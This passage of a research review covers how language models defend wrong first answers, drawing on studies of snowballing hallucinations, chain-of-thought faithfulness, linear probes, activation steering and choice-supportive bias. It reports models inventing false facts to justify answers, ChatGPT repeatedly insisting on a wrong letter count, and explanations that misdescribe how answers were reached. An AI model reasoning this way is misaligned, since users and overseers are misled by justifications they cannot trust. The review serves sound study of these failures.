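# How language models justify a wrong first judgment instead of revising it

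## What it means to defend a wrong first judgment

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue text that a user supplies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They usually give reasons with their answers. Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer first and then gives reasons to support it, even if it has to invent a fact or mechanism. In both people and machines, this is called post hoc rationalization, which means giving reasons for a conclusion that was reached before those reasons and independently of them.

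Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it is not, and offered as proof that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. The error is visible without the full multiplication, because 3 × 5 is 15 and so the product must end in 5. When the researchers asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

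GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor when asked about it separately, but gave 13 as a factor once it had written that the number was not prime, so the false factorization was not simply a failure at division. Across three kinds of question, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when the researchers presented them alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, but Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a related pattern in small open models, where one unsupported claim makes the next up to 1.71 times as likely, and this ratio grows with the size of the model.

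Three conditions together define the behavior:

1. The model reaches a wrong conclusion early, before doing the work that could support one.
2. It then produces reasons in favor of that conclusion.
3. It fails to revise, although it has the means to see the error.

"Early" is relative. In the 9677 case the conclusion came at the very start, but it could also be a guess in the second line of three pages of reasoning. "The means to see the error" might be knowledge the model shows when someone asks the question differently, a contradiction in text it has already written, or new evidence from the user. Without this condition, the definition would include every confident mistake.

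Here, "defend" describes the text a model writes, not a motive. Nothing in the 9677 exchange shows that GPT-4 wanted to be right or ever noticed that it was wrong.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) names two ways the supporting reasons can fail. Confabulation means stating false premises that support the answer, such as 13 × 745 = 9677. Non-entailment means stating true premises and drawing a conclusion that does not follow from them. When the study's researchers steered models toward wrong answers by altering the models' internal activity, the models did both, often at once.

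### What falls outside the definition

A model that repeats a false claim is not defending a wrong first judgment if it has no correct information to draw on. Zhang and colleagues found an example in GPT-4, which wrote incorrectly that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had gone to Dartmouth College. When the researchers asked separately about Smith's education, GPT-4 repeated the claim and added a graduation year, 1917. Its answers gave no sign that it could have corrected the error, so the researchers did not count the case.

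Repeating a wrong answer without giving reasons is different from justifying it. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of ChatGPT's Voice mode that went viral in September 2026. A content creator called Husk asked how many e's there are in "seventeen", which has four. Voice mode answered three, spelled the word out correctly, and answered three again. Husk kept pointing out the fourth e, but Voice mode kept answering three, even after a brief "Alright" and a silence.

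The wrong early conclusion and the failure to revise it are both very clear here, but the model never argues for its conclusion. It comes closest when it spells the word correctly and then gives a count that does not follow from the spelling, so a strict reader could call that one turn non-entailment. After that, the model only repeats the number.

The clip is also weak evidence about the best models of the time. Voice mode had told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that it was using GPT-Live-1, an older model that can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. Husk had already tried the same word on GPT-Live-1 by the time Gizmodo covered its launch in July, and the answer then was two. Because the answer changed from two to three, it looks more like a guess than a stored false belief.

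A model can also start from someone else's mistake. *PHRBench* (2026) plants false statements in the prompts of science and programming questions, then sorts the responses of 18 models by whether they go along with the falsehood, work around it, or identify and correct it. It was relatively rare for a model to correct the falsehood and also reach the right answer. This is useful evidence about how well models revise, but the experimenters wrote the false statements, so the models were not defending their own judgments. A correct final answer also does not prove that a model corrected the false statement, because a model can accept or ignore the statement and still answer correctly.

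### How far should evidence move a belief?

Sometimes sticking to the first answer is correct. If a model answers that 9677 is prime and the user insists that it isn't, the model should not budge. So there has to be some standard for when persistence is justified, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how much to change a belief H on seeing evidence E. It is easiest to use with odds:

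$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The new odds of a belief are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone is 90% sure of a diagnosis, which is odds of 9 to 1. Then a test result comes back that is 20 times more likely if the diagnosis is wrong than if it is right. The new odds are 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45 to 1, so the probability that the diagnosis is right falls to about 31%. Anyone who still reports 90% has failed to revise, and so has anyone who drops to 80% and explains away the rest of the evidence.

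Now suppose someone was 99% sure of the diagnosis before seeing the same result. The odds fall from 99:1 to 4.95:1, or about 83%, so this person should keep the diagnosis, but with less confidence. An observer who sees only that two people kept their answers can't tell which of them reasoned badly without knowing how sure each was justified in being at the start and how strong the evidence was.

The rule also shows why reasons produced to support a judgment already made are not evidence for it. If a model would have written a supporting factorization whether or not the number was prime, the factorization is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. Adding more such reasons doesn't change them either. Checking the multiplication can settle the question, because a correct factorization would prove that the number is not prime.

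*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) applies this standard to language models. In its experiments, a model answers a question with two possible answers, learns which one a second model of stated accuracy chose, and may then change its answer. If the two models' errors are independent, a model that is 90% sure should drop to about 69% and keep its answer when an adviser that is right 80% of the time disagrees. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the model should drop to about 32% and switch. Compared with this ideal, the models were too confident in their first choices and not confident enough under criticism.

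### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the user's question and everything it has already written to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

In ordinary generation, a model cannot delete what it has written. Once it writes "No", that word becomes part of the input for every later token, just like the user's question. Zhang and colleagues point out that continuing coherently after "No" means justifying it. The model can still write that it made a mistake, as GPT-4 did in a few cases, but only by adding text that contradicts what it wrote earlier.

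When a model answers a hard question in its first token, the answer is also closer to a guess than to a calculation, because the model does a limited amount of computation per token. Testing whether 9677 is prime by trial division, for example, takes 25 divisions, one for each prime up to 97.

A model that writes one token at a time can still choose how a line will end before it starts writing that line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The concept "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the concept, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

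The standard remedy for snap answers is a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. If the steps come first, each intermediate result goes into the context, and later steps can build on it. The model can try the 25 divisions before committing to an answer. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that strengthens outputs that earn a high score), to write a long chain of thought first, so that it can try an approach, find the flaw and drop it before answering.

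But the extra room does not abolish first judgments, and may just move them into the chain of thought. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. The question was when a certain researcher had received recognition from AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. The model first suggested "maybe in 2005", mentioned the man's CV and a list on the society's website as support, and then wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. This is one hand-picked example, and it fits the definition slightly awkwardly because the model may not have had the right year available at all. But it did have its own earlier uncertainty, and nothing it wrote in between was real evidence, so by Bayes' rule its confidence should have stayed the same.

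A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, even when the answer is right. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

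### The same habit in people

Psychologists described most parts of this behavior decades before chatbots existed. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with a wheel of fortune. Volunteers watched it stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it.

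People also anchor on their own half-finished work, which is closer to the 9677 case. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median guess was 2,250. Another group saw the same product written from 1 up to 8, and their median guess was 512. The answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by far too little.

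Anchoring explains a bad estimate, but participants in the anchoring experiments didn't have to defend their estimates. Confirmation bias is closer to defending a wrong first judgment. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, describe it as searching for and interpreting evidence in a way that favors a hypothesis one already has, whereas an anchor can be a meaningless number.

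*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people who want a particular conclusion try to construct a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search memory for supporting facts and combine what they know into new beliefs, without noticing that the search was biased. They accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that looks reasonable. GPT-4's case for 9677 failed on its last digit, so any such limit was much looser there. Kunda also had to answer critics who held that prior beliefs could explain all the findings without any desire for a particular conclusion. That objection is stronger for a language model, whose closest equivalent to a desire is whatever its training rewarded.

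People, too, are often wrong about why they judge as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one study, shoppers comparing garments laid out in a row strongly favored the rightmost one and said they chose it for the quality of its fabric.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated this most clearly in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to present the one the person had turned down. Many participants didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen that face. The reasons they gave can't have produced their choice, because they had chosen the other face.

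### Four views

Researchers disagree about why language models defend wrong first judgments, and about how often they do it. One view is that the answer is already fixed inside the model before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning is then written to fit. Another is that once the model has written an answer, that answer makes the text after it more likely to agree. A third is that the behavior comes from training, which can reward a convincing case for an answer whether or not the reasoning is sound. A fourth is that models usually do revise their answers when someone challenges them, and that their more common fault is giving up correct answers too easily.

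## The view that the answer is settled before the reasoning begins

On this view, a model has often committed to an answer before it writes its chain of thought, and the written steps lead up to that answer rather than produce it. If that answer is wrong, the output should look like the 9677 case in reverse order, with the false factorization first and the verdict after it.

### Taking the reasoning away

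If the reasoning produces the answer, damaging the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a large assistant model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, most three to six sentences long. Then they cut each chain short and asked for an answer at that point. In other runs, they added a mistake to one sentence and let the model continue from there, had a model reword the reasoning, or replaced all of it with dots.

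Rewording made little difference to accuracy, and the dots didn't help at all. So the model probably wasn't hiding a code in its choice of words, and it wasn't just benefiting from extra computing time. Cutting the reasoning short showed that it changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

The science result is less worrying than it sounds, because the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, which left little for the reasoning to change. A teacher who explains why ice floats also knew the answer first. But reasoning can change answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra.

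Lanham and colleagues also found that the habit was stronger in larger models. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, the written steps affected the answer less when the model was bigger or the sums were easier.

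Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, ran the cutting test on Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models. They interrupted the model after every sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. With the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average, and the rate varied widely by task. When the model had to pick a tool from a list, its choice almost never changed, whereas about half of its answers to multiple-choice questions did.

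The title of that paper claims more than the cutting test shows. Someone who adds up a column of figures, then adds it again from the bottom and gets the same total, has not changed their answer, but the second addition was a check, not an explanation. The test can't distinguish checking from explaining. When Datta and colleagues stopped the model once its answer seemed stable, they saved about 500 tokens per query and lost about 2% in accuracy, so some of the later text was still correcting mistakes.

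Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned the idea into a score, which they call Necessity. It compares the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability of the same answer when the prompt forbids reasoning:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}}{-(\log p_{\text{with}} + \log p_{\text{without}})}$$

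A score of 0 means that the answer is equally likely with or without the reasoning, which is the sign of post hoc reasoning. A high score is less informative, because a model can get one even when it would nearly always have given the same answer without reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the answer from 1% to 90%, the score is 0.96, but if it raises the probability from 90% to 99%, the score is still 0.83.

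To check the score, Liu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, to reason post hoc. They put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write out the reasoning anyway. Necessity fell, as it should, when they measured it with the answer still in the prompt. This shows that Necessity can detect when a model has already been given the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the score would detect a model defending its own wrong guess.

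### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cutting experiments examine only what a model writes. A more direct test examines the model's internals before it writes anything. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that extracts a piece of information from them.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* has the clearest version of this test. The researchers tested five small non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes/no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a short logic puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at that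 final colon, just before the reasoning.

They then took 500 training questions for each task and let the model reason and answer as usual. They averaged the activations for the questions where it ended up answering yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The result, **w**, is a direction in the space of activations that points from "no" toward "yes". For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations line up with **w**, using the cosine of the angle between them, and a higher score predicts a yes. The researchers shuffled which option was labeled A, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning which letter meant yes.

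They measured success by AUC, which is the chance that a random question the model goes on to answer yes scores higher than a random question it goes on to answer no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On 500 new questions per task, the best probes scored as follows:

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
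| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

Logical deduction is the exception. It is also the task where reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. If a model works out the answer while it writes, a probe can't find much beforehand.

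Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, but the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only whether the sentence contained an anachronism, and not the model's decision, would have failed on the questions the model got wrong. Unless a large share of those wrong answers were ones the researchers couldn't parse, the activations predicted the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Of all the probe results, this one comes closest to showing that a wrong first judgment persists through the reasoning.

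*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* gives a partial account, based on three families of models, of where a model might store an answer before it reasons. As a model reads a multiple-choice question, it records how correct each option seems in the last few tokens of that option and the separator after it. It has therefore assessed every option before it starts to reason. The researchers found less post hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which fits the weak probe results on logical deduction.

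### Pushing the model toward the other answer

A probe can find a pattern that predicts the answer but has no effect on it. To test for an effect, researchers use activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the direction was the same **w**:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha \mathbf{w}$$

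Here **x**ₜ is the activations at token *t*, and α sets the strength and direction of the push, with positive values pushing the model toward yes and negative values toward no. The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it toward the wrong answer.

A large enough push in any direction can wreck a model's output, and a model answering yes/no questions at random would change half of its answers. So the researchers also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to **w**. The share of answers changed by these random pushes leveled off at about 50%, as expected, but pushing along **w** changed more answers for every model and task. The gap was widest in the largest models, mostly because random pushes affected them less.

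The reasoning changed along with the answer. One question was whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi, the soccer player, shot a free throw. The model normally answers no and gives a correct reason. When pushed toward yes, it confabulated that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In a case of non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, a model correctly repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stand, but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

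Most cases were less tidy than Messi's. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini sort the wrong answers by type. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, while 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These incoherent answers became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that strong steering partly just breaks the steered model.

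The researchers argue that non-entailment is good evidence for a pre-committed answer, because if the written reasoning is right and the conclusion is wrong, the conclusion didn't come from the reasoning. But they steered the model at every token after the prompt, including the ones that state the answer. A nudge toward the word "no" at the end would also produce the limes case. They acknowledge this and note that a cleaner test would stop steering before the model states its answer.

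The researchers repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe worked much less well, except on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. They suspect that a reasoning model works out more of its answer in its chain of thought. The steering method may also be part of the reason. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) left the same model out of its steering tests because the model sends each token through only some of the network, which calls for a different technique.

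Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied a different decision, whether to call a tool such as a search function or reply without one. A probe predicted this decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Steering at full strength reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the model was steered. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task reversed no decisions.

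A user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it toward using a tool, it wrote that the tool only adjusts volume, then concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100." When the push changed its decision, the model usually made up support for the new one. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of its reversals toward using a tool, and they attributed 53 of them to invented facts, settings or user wishes.

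But one result is evidence against this view. On that benchmark, the same steering reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first and only 29% when it didn't. If the decision were complete before the reasoning, letting the model reason shouldn't make the decision easier to change. The researchers steered the reasoning too, so the more likely explanation is that some of the effect came from steering changing the reasoning, which then led to the tool call.

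### Asking the same question backwards

Steering experiments show what models do when a researcher forces an error on them, but not how often they do it without intervention. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tried to measure this without altering the model's internals or planting hints in the prompt. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and the same question with the places swapped. One answer has to be yes and the other no, so a model that argues for no both times has got one of them wrong.

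They collected ten answers to every question from each of 15 leading models and one model without assistant training. A contradiction could just be noise, so they counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model was right much more often on one question than on its reverse, by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions, such as all those asking which book is shorter, leaned toward yes or toward no by at least 5 points.
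- The question it did badly on was one where the right answer went against that lean.

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed out that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly said no, as it did in 198 of 200 attempts. The same argument shows that the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and said no again. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

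GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek R1's rate was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04%, or two pairs, when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens. All of these models are old now, and the trend seems encouraging, but the lowest figure slightly understates the problem. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think for up to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose to 0.25%. In examples the researchers examined, the model sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but under the higher one it kept going until it had made up a reason for yes or no.

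Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't shown what causes what. Swapping the names may change which facts the model recalls, and its answer may then follow from wrong facts. This is plausible because they deliberately chose obscure places, books and people. In about half of the flagged pairs (the median across models), only the cited facts changed, so faulty recall could explain those pairs. It can't explain another 18%, where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat.

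Even there, the model may settle very little in advance. A lean toward no across a whole group of questions is closer to a habit of answering no to questions of that form than to a judgment about any particular river. The reasoning then has to give geographical grounds for an answer that came from the habit.

### A leaning or a decision?

Suppose a model starts 80% inclined toward answer B, and its reasoning could overturn that but usually doesn't. A probe will predict the model's answers well, even though they aren't settled in advance. To show that an answer was already settled, a researcher would have to find that it stays the same when the reasoning goes against it.

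*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* includes such a test. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they swapped in similar reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers on anachronisms, a task with some of the best probes in the table. The models' initial answers on that task were therefore not firmly settled.

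What a probe detects is also not always clear. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that word, so a probe may pick up the next word rather than the decision. They tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, probing Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a probe trained to find the final answer at the same spot was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Sixteen tokens before the model wrote its final answer, the probe was still at chance, and one token before, it was right 85.7% of the time.

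This is a serious problem for probes that look partway through the reasoning, but less so for the table above, because at the colon after "step by step", the next word begins an explanation rather than the answer. Han and colleagues also found a case that goes against their argument. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. They can't say why the result reversed, because the model, the task and the type of probe all changed at once.

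How early a model settles on an answer may well depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared a probe that reads all the activations up to a given point with a separate model that reads only the text. On MMLU, the probe could predict the answer well before the text-only model could. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe showed over 90% confidence in one option from the start. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's probe began near chance and improved at about the same pace as the text-only model. The difference between the two question sets was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, where about half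 of the gap between the probe and the text-only model remained on GPQA.

The researchers also asked whether a model that writes "wait" and backtracks is really reconsidering. They conclude that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large shift, but their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU are less clear-cut. Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations made up 4.5% of reasoning steps in most responses, and 2.0% in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. So the model sometimes appeared to reconsider in its written reasoning when the probe showed no large shift.

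The case for this view is therefore strongest on easy questions, where the early answer is usually right and explaining it afterwards does little harm. The harmful cases are questions that seem easy to the model but aren't. One MMLU question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first leaned toward the answer that is right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that wrong answer rose to 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions and changed its answer.

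## The view that a model is held by its own first answer

A first answer can also be little more than a guess, made without a settled decision. On this view, the model sticks to that answer only because it has already written it, and it would have defended the opposite answer if it had written that instead.

### Questions too hard for one word

Zhang and colleagues first stated this view clearly. They wanted questions that a model would answer before explaining, but that no model could work out in a single token. They wrote three sets of 500 questions. Each question in the first set was whether a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. In the second set, it was whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. In the third, it was whether a traveler could get from one city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities.

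The right answer was yes for every number question and no for every senator and flight question. A model that got one wrong therefore had to support its answer with a false claim of a predictable kind, such as a factorization or a flight that wasn't on the list. The researchers could extract that claim and ask the same model about it in a new session.

GPT-4 began its answer with yes or no 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, did so 98.40% of the time. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%. Both models justified every wrong answer they gave. In the new sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own.

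Those rejections are hard to explain by ignorance. GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, attended the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked separately where Hale went to college, it named Bowdoin College. As with 9677, GPT-4 got the fact wrong only after writing an answer that depended on it.

A habit of answering no could explain the results on prime numbers. A model with that habit would answer no both when asked whether the number is prime and when asked about each factor, without any knowledge of the right answers. The habit can't explain the other two sets, where the wrong first answer was yes and the model then answered no to the details.

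Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors, but when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a claim of this kind about 95% of the time. A model could also commit to something much smaller than the answer. While tracing a route, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E, when there were two, and then made up a third, to city C. When asked separately, it said that this flight did not exist. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models also sometimes get a fact wrong in the middle of a chain of thought but right when asked about it in isolation.

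None of this rules out the view that the answer was settled before the model wrote it. A model whose answer was already fixed internally as "No" would also write "No" and then invent a factor. To tell the two views apart, a researcher has to change or remove the written answer and keep the question the same.

### Showing a model its own answer, or hiding it

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) draws most of its results from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In the second, it saw the question again with advice from another model and gave a final answer.

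The researchers varied three things in the second turn:

- The model's first answer was either visible or replaced with "xx".
- The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out.
- The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

The researchers invented the adviser, so they could control what it said. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to bring confidence closer to its actual accuracy. They could measure confidence before and after the advice with no record of the first answer in the second turn. Researchers can't run the same experiment on people, because people remember what they chose.

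The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When its first answer was visible and it received no advice, the model never changed its answer. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no information that the model couldn't get from the question. This is choice-supportive bias, meaning extra confidence in an answer because one has already chosen it.

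Disagreement had the opposite effect. When the first answer was hidden, a dissenting adviser moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while an agreeing adviser moved it only 1.10 times as far. Advice from an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% is no more informative than a coin toss, so it should have no effect. But when such an adviser disagreed, the model switched answers more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

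The table shows the average gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence it should have had under Bayes' rule. A positive number means the model was too confident.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

In the bottom right cell, the model overrates its own answer and overreacts to the criticism, and the two errors nearly cancel. The model can therefore look fairly sensible, and an observer who measures only how often it changes its mind could miss both errors.

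Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was still processing the question or just copying the visible answer. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. The bias was just as strong with made-up cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so it doesn't depend on prompt text outweighing facts the model has to recall.

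One follow-up changed only whose answer the model was told it was seeing. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, the model changed it 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden, so the bias had disappeared. On this task, the bias appears only when the model treats the visible answer as its own, which rules out the simplest version of this view, that any visible answer sways the model.

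Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency. The model could also be imitating text written by people, in which speakers usually stand by what they have said and feel free to contradict others. Some further evidence suggests that imitation isn't the full explanation. Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found a stronger bias when the prompt implied that the model was in control. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) describes a study in which GPT became more positive about Vladimir Putin after writing positively about him. Steven Lehr, one of the researchers, accepted that the earlier text could explain some of the change, but said it could not explain why the change was much larger when GPT had a choice about what to write.

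GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also preferred their visible answers. But the models wrote only a letter in all of these latitude tests, so the tests show that models fail to revise their answers, without showing that they invent reasons for them.

### Two conversations that differ by one token

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of the written word more strictly, in 22 open models with between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters. Each conversation had two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong filled in the first answer for the model, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured how far this moved the second answer:

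$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers yes to the second question. If κ is positive, the first answer makes the same answer to the second question more likely. The two conversations differ only in the token that gives the first answer, so no earlier decision can explain any difference in ℓ.

Armstrong then found a single yes-versus-no direction for each model, as the probe experiments had. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the models trained as assistants. So the written answer changes the model's internal state, and later answers depend on that change.

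Still, consistency is often reasonable. Someone who has called chess a sport has some reason to be wary of calling it mainly a hobby, and most of these questions have no agreed answer. The effect also isn't simply a tendency to repeat earlier answers, since in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the instructions at the start of the conversation reversed how it used the mark.

### The same mistake in two places

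If a model treats its own words differently from other people's, it should be worse at correcting its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. A prefill is text that an experimenter places in the model's turn and that the model continues as if it had written it. The mistakes ranged from "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1 to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

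Tsui compared how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

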